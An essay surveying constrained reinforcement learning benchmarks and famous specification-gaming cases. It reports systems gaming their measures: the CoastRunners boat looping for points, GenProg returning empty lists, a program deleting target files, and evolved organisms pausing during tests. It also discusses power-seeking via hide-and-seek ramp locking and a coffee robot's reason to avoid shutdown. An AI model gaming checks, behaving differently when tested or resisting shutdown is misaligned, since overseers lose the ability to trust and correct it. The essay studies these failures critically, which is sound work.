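In reply, Ray and colleagues argued that constraints are compatible with learning from people. Researchers were already training reward models on human preferences, and the same techniques could produce a cost function. They also conjectured that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s would make safety requirements easier to learn and to carry over to new tasks. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching it to assemble another.

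That answer is sensible, but the Safety Gym experiments don't test it. The cost functions are handwritten and correct by definition, and the 2019 results don't involve transfer from one task to another.

CoastRunners is a better test of both positions. The boat kept crashing and catching fire, so an obvious constraint is a limit on crashes. In the invented 200-second game from earlier, racing at once earns 400 points and looping throughout earns 1,000. If the boat can circle the lagoon without hitting anything, both plans satisfy the limit and looping still earns more, because a constraint rules out some policies without changing how the others rank. The boat would then keep looping, but without crashing. A crash limit would get it out of the lagoon only if looping there made crashes hard to avoid, which is unclear from OpenAI's post.

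The designer could put the missing aim into the constraint instead, with a cost of 1 for every second before the boat finishes. The fastest possible race takes 100 seconds, so the designer sets the limit at an average of 110 to allow a little slack. The boat then has to race in most games. The designer doesn't need to know that the lagoon exists, because the algorithm raises the penalty until the average time is low enough. This is an advantage over the finishing bonus, whose size depended on how many points the lagoon yielded.

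Even so, the best policy under this constraint abandons one race in ten. If the boat loops for ten seconds in every game and then races, it averages 110 seconds and 450 points. If it races at once in nine games out of ten and loops for the whole of the tenth, it still averages 110 seconds, since (9 × 100 + 200)/10 = 110, but its average score rises to (9 × 400 + 1,000)/10 = 460.

So the objection is right about the boat's main fault. No limit on harmful side effects would have required the agent to finish the race, and to add a constraint that did, the designer would first have had to notice that the score left finishing out. But Ray and colleagues have a point about the crashes. A rule against crashing would also be useful in a racing game with a completely different scoring system, and the designer wouldn't have to guess how many points to deduct for a crash.

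The same division applies to hide-and-seek. A limit on departures could have replaced the 10-point penalty for leaving the play area, which was the kind of fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues criticized. But nobody would have written a limit on riding boxes before seeing a seeker ride one.

### Steadying the penalty

The first major follow-up came from inside the project. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) set out to fix a flaw in the Lagrangian update. With that update, in most Safety Gym environments they tried, the cost overshot the limit and settled slowly, or kept swinging above and below it.

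The swings come from the update rule, which keeps raising λ as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. λ is therefore highest just as the cost falls to the limit, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary. λ then drifts down until the agent exceeds the cost limit again. Thermostats and other controllers that respond only to accumulated error show the same pattern.

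Stooke and colleagues used the engineers' remedy, a PID controller, which adds two terms to the accumulated one. The proportional term depends on how far the current cost is from the limit. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. The table continues the earlier example, with an invented weight of 0.01 on the proportional term and no derivative term. For simplicity, it uses the same costs with and without the proportional term.

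| Average cost in the batch | λ, ordinary rule | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The penalty now rises sharply at the first violation and falls faster once the robot is within the limit. In the experiments, this damped most of the oscillations, including on Doggo, while the robots still earned high returns. It also worked over a wide range of step sizes, so the method needs less tuning.

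Stooke and colleagues claimed a new state of the art on Safety Gym, but their numbers aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Of the four tasks in their main comparison, only the simplest, which used the Point robot, kept the original limit of 25. The limit was 50 for the Car task and one Doggo task, and 200 for the other Doggo task. A limit of 200 lets Doggo spend a fifth of its time in unsafe contact, which makes the problem much easier than the one on which PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.0. Stooke and colleagues also measured safety during training by adding up only the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues had argued against doing this because costs below the limit are harmful too.

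Later tests of the PID method gave conflicting results. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposed a rival method, found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. On a task called Car Goal, the PID method's cost averaged 13.7 per episode, but about one episode in a hundred reached 83 or more, so the average was a poor guide to the worst cases. The rival method, which aims to keep nearly every episode within the cost limit, averaged 0.22.

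### The successor benchmarks

OpenAI no longer maintains the Safety Gym code, and the project's README lists it as an archive with no updates expected. The code depends on mujoco-py, a library that connects Python to the physics simulator MuJoCo. Support for mujoco-py also ended after 2021. Researchers who wanted to keep using the tasks needed a new version.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provided one in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the closest thing to a direct successor to Safety Gym. The team, mostly at Peking University, kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots and the original three tasks, rebuilt the software to work with MuJoCo directly, and adjusted Point and Car so that they shook less. They added two more robots, tasks with speed limits, tasks in which several agents control one body, and more realistic camera images. They also published their own versions of 16 algorithms.

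The Safety-Gymnasium results come close to an independent check on the 2019 results. On the nine easier tasks that Safety-Gymnasium inherited, Ji and colleagues reported average returns of 0.30 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.52 for TRPO-Lagrangian, relative to PPO without constraints. The original averages on the same tasks were 0.354 and 0.509. Staying near the limit therefore reduced returns by about as much as before, even with new code and slightly different robots. Both methods still exceeded the limit on some tasks.

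Later tests only partly confirmed CPO's poor results. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations, including OpenAI's, on two Point tasks and two Car tasks. CPO exceeded the cost limit in all twelve cases, so a simple programming error is an unlikely explanation. But the size of the violation depended heavily on the implementation. In one Point task, OpenAI's reached three times the limit and the new one reached 1.6 times. On the three easier Doggo tasks, the new CPO always stayed within the limit and beat PPO-Lagrangian on two of them, with returns of 0.30 and 0.46 against 0.05 and 0.09. The 2019 ranking is best read as a finding about simple robots and particular implementations.

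PID control performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian. Ji and colleagues found that it spent less of its training far above the limit. On the nine inherited tasks, it ended within the limit seven times, compared with six for PPO-Lagrangian, but its average return was only 0.11.

Carnegie Mellon researchers Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) say they developed *GUARD* from Safety Gym and two other code libraries. They criticized Safety Gym for lacking drones, robot arms and tasks such as chasing or defending, and for treating contact between objects crudely. GUARD addresses these shortcomings and bases every algorithm on the same learning method, TRPO, so that differences in the results should come from how each algorithm handles safety.

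Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* by extending the general Gym interface, which OpenAI had also used for Safety Gym, rather than by extending Safety Gym itself. They added constraints and simulated disturbances so that researchers could compare RL with methods from control engineering on the same problems.

*SafeDreamer* (2023) also followed up the idea that agents should learn a model of their surroundings, testing such an approach on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks. These correspond to the six tasks that Ray and colleagues had recommended for people with limited computing power, minus the one with Doggo. The experiments gave the agent front and rear camera views and changed how the software represents the robot's state, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.

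By the mid-2020s, Safety-Gymnasium was the usual recommendation. The README of a competing suite, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Bullet Safety Gym* (2024), lists that project as also archived and points readers to Safety-Gymnasium. Work on Safety-Gymnasium had slowed too. A snapshot from about 2025 in RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium* shows no code changes in the previous nine months. This is weak evidence about how many people use it, since a finished benchmark can remain useful for years without changes. For running the tasks in 2026, it is still a better starting point than OpenAI's archived code.

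In 2019 OpenAI hoped that developers would one day measure the safety of their systems as routinely as accuracy, and that governments might use such measures to set standards. Achiam, one of Safety Gym's creators, was much more cautious in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). He wrote that the benchmark can show whether a learning procedure is well designed, but is not useful for judging the safety of a system intended for deployment. He called its hazards crude representations of those in robotics.

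Achiam thought AI safety researchers should borrow more from nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineering, where teams analyse hazards early, turn them into explicit requirements and check those requirements throughout a system's life. Constrained RL enters that process after somebody has written the requirement. As an example, he said that even the best constrained RL algorithm won't make a medical chatbot's advice reliable without correct medical data and a way to score the answers.

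### Constraints for language models

Researchers later tested the suggestion that people could supply the cost function in language models. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method from Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan and colleagues, asks people to judge which of two answers is more helpful and, separately, which is less harmful. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learns a cost from the harmfulness judgements. The language model then learns to maximise the reward while a Lagrangian penalty keeps the average cost under a limit.

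For example, suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, while a more careful answer scores 3 and −1. A negative harm score means the answer is harmless. With λ at 0.5, the first answer scores higher overall, 4 to 3.5. With λ at 1, the careful answer does, 4 to 3. As in Safety Gym, nobody has to decide in advance how much helpfulness a given amount of harm is worth.

The method uses the same formalism as the benchmarks, and several of its developers, including Pan and Jiaming Ji, also worked on Safety-Gymnasium. Ji and colleagues cite the method as evidence that constrained training can make language models less toxic. Calling it a product of Safety Gym would exaggerate the connection, because it doesn't use Safety Gym's robots or tasks, and constrained optimization was already decades old. Its main similarity to the 2019 paper is the proposal to learn from people what a system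 shouldn't do and keep that separate from what it should do.

Learning the cost also brings back the problems of learned rewards. The people judging harm can be mistaken, as they were with the robot gripper, and a language model trained hard against the cost network may find answers the network wrongly scores as harmless. The measured cost would then stay within the limit while the real harm exceeded it. Safety Gym can't reveal this failure because the measured cost and the real cost are the same number in its environments.

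## Why did these examples become standard when similar ones were known?

Researchers had seen the same kinds of behaviour long before OpenAI did. Most of the older cases come from artificial evolution, in which software generates random candidate designs, scores each one with a fitness function, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. The fitness function plays the same role as the reward function in RL and can go wrong in the same ways.

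### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred simulated creatures made of blocks, testing several hundred at a time on tasks such as swimming or moving over land. The algorithm changed both their bodies and the networks that controlled them.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Sims first tried to evolve walking by scoring each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. This produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some turned somersaults, which kept their speed up for longer. Sims fixed this by letting each creature's body settle before he started measuring.

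In water, some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors built up in the simulator's calculations and pushed the creatures along at impossible speeds. Others knocked two of their own corners together and set off a collision error that threw them into the air. Sims wrote in 1994 that such bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

So 22 years before the boat, Sims already had an example of a badly chosen score and several examples of environment exploits. He had an arms race as well. In a separate experiment, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the first creature's basic score was

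f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

A creature that finishes 1 unit away while its rival is 3 units away scores 1.5, and the rival scores 0.5. If it knocks the rival back to 7 units, its score rises to 1.75. The two scores always add up to 2, so one creature can gain only if the other loses, as in hide-and-seek. Sims reported a variety of strategies and counterstrategies, but he judged them by eye because he had no overall measure of success. This time he expected that some creatures would just fall onto the cube, so he made taller ones start further back.

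The CoastRunners researchers hadn't written the score their agent was trained on, whereas readers could easily blame the falling creatures on Sims's choice of measure. The game's designers wrote the scoring system for people, most of whom did try to win the race, and it failed when an RL agent played instead. RL had also just become famous through AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016.

### Stories that nobody wrote down

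Lehman and colleagues collected their cases by asking for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists. They received 90 and published 32, which came from the work of more than 50 researchers. Most had spread by word of mouth, often as comic relief in talks.

Lehman and colleagues gave several reasons why so few similar examples had been published. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The surprises usually had little to do with the question under study, or interfered with studying it. By convention, papers also report only the final successful experiments.

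Some of the anecdotes are at least as striking as the boat. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One candidate effectively tampered with its reward by deleting the files, after which it and its competitors got perfect scores.

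In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a tic-tac-toe competition on an infinite board. One evolved program won many games by requesting a move very far away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed.

Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms that copy themselves, wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. He measured every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. He then made the inputs match those of the normal environment, but organisms that used their faster method only some of the time could still pass.

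The case most similar to the boat comes from the University of Freiburg, where researchers evolved players for the Atari game Q\*bert. One player found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly, taking the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. In some ways Q\*bert is better evidence than CoastRunners, since the researchers named their algorithm and gave scores. But it depends on a bug that even the game's original developers didn't know about, whereas CoastRunners appears to have worked as its makers intended.

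### Arms races before hide-and-seek

Competition also had a long history. In 1990 Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs compete for processor time to copy themselves. Some evolved into parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. Others became immune, parasites got around the immunity, and hyper-parasites then stole processor time from the parasites. Lehman and colleagues say all this began the first time Tierra ran without crashing. Hide-and-seek's six stages are therefore a long chain for RL but not for artificial evolution.

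OpenAI had its own precedent. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simulated bodies, some four-legged and some human-shaped, in four games, including sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout. The winner generally gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. The agents learned to tackle, duck and fool their opponents, although they got no direct reward for those skills.

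An agent that moves at random almost never scores a goal, so for roughly the first 10 to 15 percent of training Bansal and colleagues also rewarded basics such as standing and moving forward. In the shootout, a successful defender could earn up to 1,000 extra points for touching the ball and staying on its feet, because this made the defending look more realistic. The hide-and-seek agents received no such rewards. They also had objects to use, and Baker and colleagues could identify when each strategy appeared and which earlier one it countered. Igor Mordatch worked on both papers.

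Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind set out the theory in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, which introduced the word "autocurriculum" in March 2019, six months before the hide-and-seek paper. They started from what they called the "problem problem", which is that an agent gets only as clever as its tasks require, and people can't design new tasks fast enough. For example, if a single player puts black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible, the best plan is to line the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones makes the game Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

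Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that competition might not keep producing new strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, players cycle through the same few strategies, and agents that forget how to beat old strategies can get stuck in the same way. Their paper was a conceptual manifesto, and hide-and-seek provided a concrete example of its idea, with strategies that built on one another through six stages. Baker and colleagues took the term "autocurriculum" from Leibo's group and placed their work in the tradition of Sims and Bansal.

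Specialists disagreed about how much the hide-and-seek result added. Leibo told Quanta Magazine that the game was another robust example of the process. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, said he saw "no groundbreaking methods" and asked whether anyone should be surprised after AI's successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft. He was right about the methods, which were mostly standard ones applied on a large scale. But almost anyone can see why a hider would lock up a ramp, which made the result much easier to understand than a new strategy in StarCraft.

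Safety Gym also had a predecessor, the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues. Safety Gym replaced the grids with simulated robots and added a standard way to report safety violations alongside reward.

### How the examples spread

Researchers were citing the boat within a year of OpenAI's post. When Leike and colleagues listed the problems that their gridworlds tested, they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for side effects but the short blog post for reward gaming, although *Concrete Problems* had discussed reward gaming at much greater length.

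In April 2018, a month after Lehman's collection appeared, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published a master list of 30 examples of specification gaming. She drew on that collection and on lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and invited readers to submit more. The list is a spreadsheet in which each example has a row with a one-sentence description, authors, a title and a link. It includes both the CoastRunners boat and the bicycle from 1998.

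By the time Krakovna looked back on the project, readers had added 20 more examples. She estimated she had spent about ten hours on it in total. She thought people had taken it up because it was fun, standardized, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. She had seen many of them post their favourite examples on Twitter.

Another reason, according to one reader, is that real examples are more convincing than invented ones. Before the list existed, he often had to make up an example of specification gaming in the middle of a conversation. He was confident that his examples were representative, but his point was weaker because he couldn't say they had really happened. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook had a good invented example, a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so that it can collect it again. The boat did much the same thing in a real experiment.

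When Krakovna and colleagues published DeepMind's article on the subject in April 2020, the list had about 60 examples. Their first example from AI was a robot arm, not the boat. The arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down.

Hide-and-seek became a standard example in a different way. Quanta Magazine covered it in November 2019 as a story about invention, highlighted box surfing, and didn't discuss safety. The agents' appearance also suited the story, since OpenAI's programmers had drawn them as little jelly monsters with big heads and wide smiles.

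Both stories appear in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a December 2021 briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It explains specification gaming with the boat, the tic-tac-toe player, robots that wiggled up walls in a video game, and the box surfers. Rudner and Toner then tell policymakers not to worry much about robots that exploit simulator bugs, because engineers usually notice these problems before a system leaves the laboratory, and to worry more about faults that appear slowly or only at large scale. Their examples are social media feeds that promote extremist content because it keeps people engaged, and an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down women's résumés.

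By September 2025, the boat example had appeared in teaching material. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, written to accompany a textbook on AI and values, summarizes the experiment and sets discussion questions. The first is how OpenAI could have avoided the exploit, and the suggested answer is to reward the agent for completing the race. Students who stop there will miss that a boat with a finishing bonus may still loop before finishing.

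### What changed in the retelling

OpenAI described an agent that it trained on the game's own score for an internal benchmark. Later accounts changed some of the details.

| Later account | What it says | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | The agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting green blocks | The game awarded the points |
| Rudner and Toner | The boat set itself on fire in a harbor | The boat caught fire while circling in a lagoon |
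| Broadview Press | CoastRunners is an Atari game | OpenAI ran it on Universe and didn't call it an Atari game |
| AI Incident Database | OpenAI deployed the system, which harmed OpenAI | The agent was part of an internal experiment |

Most of these slips are harmless. For example, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a version of the paper by Skalse and colleagues, says the boat collects "powerups" when it actually hits targets. DeepMind's "shaping reward" matters more because it changes what the researchers seem to have done wrong. A reader of DeepMind's article would probably think they had added points for hitting targets and done it badly. In OpenAI's account, they added nothing and trusted a score that came with the game. Someone who learned only DeepMind's version might be careful about adding rewards but still accept a ready-made metric without checking it.

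The incident database could mislead anyone who uses it to count failures. It lists the boat as "post-deployment" in a block of labels marked as machine-classified, so a researcher who filtered for harm from deployed systems would pick up a video-game experiment. The same block puts the boat under AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. That label also gets the cause wrong, because the agent was pursuing the score that OpenAI had trained it to maximize.

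Accounts of hide-and-seek have also become less exact. Rudner and Toner included surfing among tricks that exploit simulation bugs. Surfing is physically impossible, as they said, but it came from a movement rule the designers had chosen, not from a bug. Quanta Magazine wrote that the simulator prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but didn't mention that hiders had learned to push ramps through walls.

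Later accounts of the boat add no evidence because they all go back to the same post, so someone who has read about it in a policy brief, a conference paper and a textbook has read about only one experiment.

### Which explanations hold up?

The boat comes with a short video, which surely helped. In a saved copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet, the boat's row links to a YouTube clip, while the bicycle's row has no video. But Sims also had video, in 1994. His four-minute film shows the creatures swimming, jumping and fighting over the cube, and that year they also appeared on the American public television series *Scientific American Frontiers*, where the actor Alan Alda discussed them. Lehman and colleagues call them some of the most iconic products of digital evolution. The film may well have made the creatures famous as a demonstration of what evolution can do, but it didn't make them a standard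 warning about badly chosen objectives.

Humour alone doesn't explain much either. Sims links to a reel of "bloopers" in which his creatures cheat, and the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected had been getting laughs at conferences for years without becoming known outside the field.

Having a goal that needs no explanation seems to matter more. Everyone knows the goal of a boat race and can see from a few seconds of video that the boat isn't racing, while Q\*bert's blinking platforms mean nothing to someone who hasn't played the game. But walking is as easy to understand as racing, and the falling creatures didn't catch on in the same way.

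An example can't have needed a well-known laboratory's name to be chosen. Rudner and Toner used a player from a university class competition as their second example, and Krakovna and colleagues took one of theirs from a YouTube channel, Code Bullet. OpenAI's name wasn't enough to make an example popular either. OpenAI later reported the same kind of looping in two other games, Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, but none of the later accounts in the table uses them. It had mentioned those games in passing in a software announcement, whereas the boat had its own post.

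The CoastRunners post probably became standard mainly because it is entirely about one failure. Its title, "Faulty reward functions in the wild", names the problem a writer would cite it to illustrate, and Amodei and Clark brought up the design of safe AI systems just before they introduced the game. Sims and the bicycle researchers had also published their examples, but in papers about something else, where the odd behaviour was a difficulty on the way to the main result.

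The tic-tac-toe player supports this explanation. The story dates from 1997. Lehman and colleagues gave it its own heading in a 2018 paper, and by 2021 it was in a briefing for policymakers, even though it had no video and did not come from a famous laboratory. Hide-and-seek also fits. The hide-and-seek paper lists the agents' exploits in one paragraph near the end, but OpenAI's blog post about it has a section on surprising behaviours with its own link, and Rudner and Toner cite that link.

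This judgement still rests on a handful of cases. The boat example combined the video, the simple goal, the joke, the laboratory and the post, so nobody can measure how much each contributed.

### Why Safety Gym did not become a story

Safety Gym came from a well-known laboratory and had its own blog post and simulated robots that are easy to film. Researchers used it to develop new training methods, criticized its tasks and eventually rebuilt it as Safety-Gymnasium. But it produced no single memorable scene like the CoastRunners boat circling in a lagoon.

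Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. OpenAI expected the boat to race, so its failure to do so was a surprise, and the hide-and-seek agents' box surfing was even less expected. Safety Gym's designers included hazards on purpose, so the benchmark was working as intended when a robot ran into one. Its main results are averages over 18 environments, which are useful to someone choosing an algorithm but hard to retell.

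Safety Gym produced one result that would make a good story. The four-legged robot Doggo, trained under a safety limit with one of the Lagrangian methods, came close to satisfying the limit but got almost nothing done. Ray and colleagues reported this as numbers in a table. With a video and a post of its own, it might have become a standard example of a machine that is safe only because it accomplishes so little.

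The CoastRunners boat example is easy to retell, but researchers couldn't use it to compare algorithms until Leike and colleagues rebuilt the race as a gridworld.

### Would such examples have circulated without OpenAI?

Without the boat, writers would almost certainly have had other good examples to use. Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples had 30 entries when she published it. Many came from people who had no connection with OpenAI, and some were older than the company. DeepMind opened its own article with an example about a Lego block. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had also made the general argument before the boat post appeared, and it included the real example of a circuit that turned into a radio.

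Lehman and colleagues wanted to preserve their field's stories and persuade biologists that digital evolution is worth studying. They discuss AI safety only near the end, as one of several fields that might learn from the anecdotes. Their collection, the largest of older cases, would therefore probably have appeared anyway, but people in AI safety might not have noticed it so quickly. By 2018 they had been citing the boat for more than a year, which may have made them readier to see falling creatures and deleted files as examples of the same problem.

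Hide-and-seek was easier to replace as a warning about simulators than as a demonstration of an autocurriculum. Rudner and Toner mention it in the same sentence as the wall-climbing robots, and their point would hold without it. As demonstrations of an autocurriculum, Tierra's parasites are hard to picture, and the sumo wrestlers' skills don't form such a clear sequence. DeepMind already had the theory and was working on multi-agent games, so it might have produced a similar demonstration within a few years.

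The record can't show how much attention the subject would have received without OpenAI. The later accounts of the boat come only from writers who chose that example, so they can't show how many people explained the problem with a different example or with none. They also can't show whether the boat persuaded anyone. One reader of Krakovna's list found the examples great fun but thought it obvious that machines would behave this way, and couldn't see why people needed convincing.

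## What do the examples prove in arguments about AI risk?

Writers on AI risk use the boat and the hide-and-seek agents to argue that objectives are hard to specify, that stronger systems will find more loopholes, and that trained agents will seek power without being told to. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make all three arguments in one chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The chapter is about "rogue AIs", which they define as systems that pursue goals against human interests. They warn at the start of the chapter that the mechanisms it describes are more speculative than those in the rest of their survey.

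### Are objectives hard to specify?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the boat in an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Designers often can't state or measure exactly what they want, so they train AI systems on a proxy.
2. Training on a proxy can produce behaviour that scores well and defeats the purpose.
3. Human values are much harder to state than the aim of a boat race.
4. So a system trained on a proxy for human values may do things people don't want, and if it is powerful enough the result could be a catastrophe.

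The boat is direct evidence that training on a proxy can defeat its purpose. One case is enough, because the claim is only that this can happen.

CoastRunners is weaker evidence that objectives are hard to state. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if it is hard to specify what we want from a boat-racing AI, it will be much harder to capture human values. But the aim of a boat race isn't very hard to specify. A reward of minus one point for every second before the finish comes close. An untrained boat might take a very long time to learn from this reward, but that is a problem with training rather than with the objective. OpenAI used the game's own score and didn't try to write such a reward.

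The boat example mainly shows that competent people will accept a convenient measure without checking it. That warning is useful because it applies even to easy objectives, but the example is little evidence of how hard human values are to specify. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that philosophers have tried for millennia to describe morality precisely, which supports the claim that values are hard to specify without needing the boat example.

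They also give an example from medicine. A 2019 study examined software that picked out patients who might need extra care, partly on the basis of their recent healthcare costs. Less money goes to black patients than to white patients with the same needs, so the software gave the same risk rating to a white patient and a considerably sicker black one. It flagged fewer than half as many black patients as it should have. Cost was a biased measure of illness from the start, so the software didn't have to search for a loophole. The case shows that designers in real institutions choose bad proxies, with serious results, but it doesn't show what happens when training optimizes hard for one. The boat example does show that, though only in a game, so the argument is stronger with both.

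### "Just close the loophole"

Many people react to the boat by suggesting a fix. Krakovna often heard this when she showed people a single case from her list of specification gaming examples. She answered that any one loophole can seem obvious in hindsight, but fifty are much less obvious and make it easier to see that patching them one at a time doesn't scale.

In one entry on the list, somebody connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, then rewarded speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. A fix is easy to think of after hearing the story, but the owner would have needed to think of it beforehand.

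Krakovna's answer is good, but it proves less than it seems to because the fifty loopholes came from many different tasks. They show that many designers missed something, but someone building a single system might only have to fix two or three. Hide-and-seek is better evidence on this point because one simulator had several loopholes: hiders ran off the map, seekers rode on boxes, and ramps went through walls. The penalty for leaving the play area did not prevent the other two.

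How much this matters depends on how many loopholes a system has and how good the tests are. Suppose testing catches each loophole with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one slips through is 10 percent with one loophole, 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty. Nobody knows how many loopholes a real system has. The harm from a missed loophole also varies. The designer of a simulated boat race can watch a video of the failure and edit the reward, but the operator of a power grid may not discover a loophole until it causes a blackout.

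Another objection is that nothing went wrong with the AI, because the boat did exactly what earned it points. That is true, and it is consistent with the argument, which is about the difference between the score and the intended goal.

Still, the objection rules out some readings of the example. The boat didn't disobey an instruction, hide anything or resist correction. It pursued a goal "against our interests" only in the sense that OpenAI had rewarded it for the wrong thing. Someone who reads about the boat in a chapter on rogue AIs could easily get a different impression.

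### Do stronger optimizers find more loopholes?

Hendrycks and colleagues go on to argue that the more intelligent an AI is, the better it will be at gaming its proxy. With one step filled in, the argument is:

1. Complicated tasks contain loopholes that their designers haven't noticed.
2. A more capable system searches more widely or more cleverly, so it finds loopholes that a weaker one misses.
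3. Some of those loopholes pay better than doing the task properly.
4. People will give more capable systems more power to act.
5. So gaming will do more harm as AI improves.

The argument's one unstated step is that the loophole yields at least as much reward as the intended behaviour. The argument needs this step because training won't reinforce a loophole that yields less.

Box surfing is the best evidence for this argument from the three OpenAI projects. The people who built the simulator and watched the agents play expected nothing new after ramp defence, but they were wrong about what the simulator allowed.

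The surfing agents had the same network and learning algorithm as the earlier ones, but they had practiced more and their opponents had just taken away their ramps. They weren't more intelligent in the sense that worries people about future AI. The result shows that more search can find more loopholes in one environment. Since Baker and colleagues expected no further stages after the sixth, someone could also cite the experiment as a case where the loopholes run out. The argument about advanced AI depends on the real world having many more loopholes than an arena with nine boxes and two ramps, which seems very likely, but hide-and-seek can't show it.

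The CoastRunners boat can't show whether more capable agents game their rewards more, because OpenAI didn't compare a weaker agent with a stronger one. In later studies, greater capability often made gaming worse in Pan and colleagues' simulations but made little difference in Gao and colleagues' language models.

A more capable system may understand better what its designers meant, but this helps only if something in the training also rewards acting on that understanding. Hendrycks and colleagues write that more intelligent systems could be more reliable and avoid failures, but that intelligence doesn't necessarily make a system honest or averse to power. If OpenAI is right that the CoastRunners boat scored more by looping than it could have in any normal race, then an agent that knew all about boat races would still have earned more by looping, and training would still have reinforced that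 behavior.

### Do agents seize resources nobody told them to seek?

The argument about power uses hide-and-seek:

1. Power and resources are useful for a very wide range of goals.
2. RL agents learn whatever helps with their objective, including steps that nobody rewarded directly.
3. Some future systems will have goals that conflict with people's.
4. So unless developers work against it, some of these systems will try to gain power at people's expense.

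Hendrycks and colleagues use the hide-and-seek experiment to support the claim that agents learn steps nobody rewarded. They cite the hiders' shelters, not the locked ramps. The hiders earned points only for staying out of sight, but they learned to use tools "as an instrumental goal, which made them more powerful."

The hiders learned a useful step, building a shelter, without a direct reward for it. A chess program rewarded only for winning does the same when it learns to control the centre of the board. Hardly anyone disputes that trained agents do this. Describing a shelter as power makes the example sound like stronger evidence of power-seeking than it is, since a shelter only helps with hiding, which is what the hiders were trained to do.

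Locking the ramps is more relevant, because the hiders put a resource they didn't need out of the seekers' reach. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains that an agent in a competitive environment has an incentive to control resources that would be useful to its opponents, as well as those it can use itself.

The scoring rule shows how much it can pay. Suppose that, of the 144 steps that count, the seekers see a hider in 60 if they have a ramp and in 10 if they don't. At one point gained or lost per step, the hiders score 84 − 60 = 24 with the ramp free and 134 − 10 = 124 with it locked. Locking it gains them 100 points and costs the seekers 100. (The 60 and the 10 are invented.)

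All of that gain comes from the zero-sum rule. If the hiders earned points for something the seekers couldn't affect, locking a ramp would only waste their time, and training would not reinforce it. This fits the order of events in the experiment, where the hiders learned to lock boxes early on but learned to lock the ramps away only after the seekers had started climbing them. If the hiders had picked up a general tendency to grab whatever they could control, they should have locked the ramps much sooner. So ramp locking is evidence that agents learn to deny resources to an opponent when doing so earns them reward, not that they have a general drive for power. A direct test would be to put the same agents in a game with no opponents and count how many objects they locked.

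The version of the experiment with food better illustrates the worry about power, because the hiders disabled the seekers as well as their tools. They pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in. This example has the same limitation, though, because the rules again made every loss for one team a gain for the other.

The best reply is that conflict doesn't need a zero-sum game. Hendrycks and colleagues use the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot asked to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it no longer exists, so even this trivial task gives it a reason to preserve itself. Anyone who might switch it off then becomes an obstacle, although nobody designed a contest. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on hide-and-seek, where no player could be switched off and no human was supervising.

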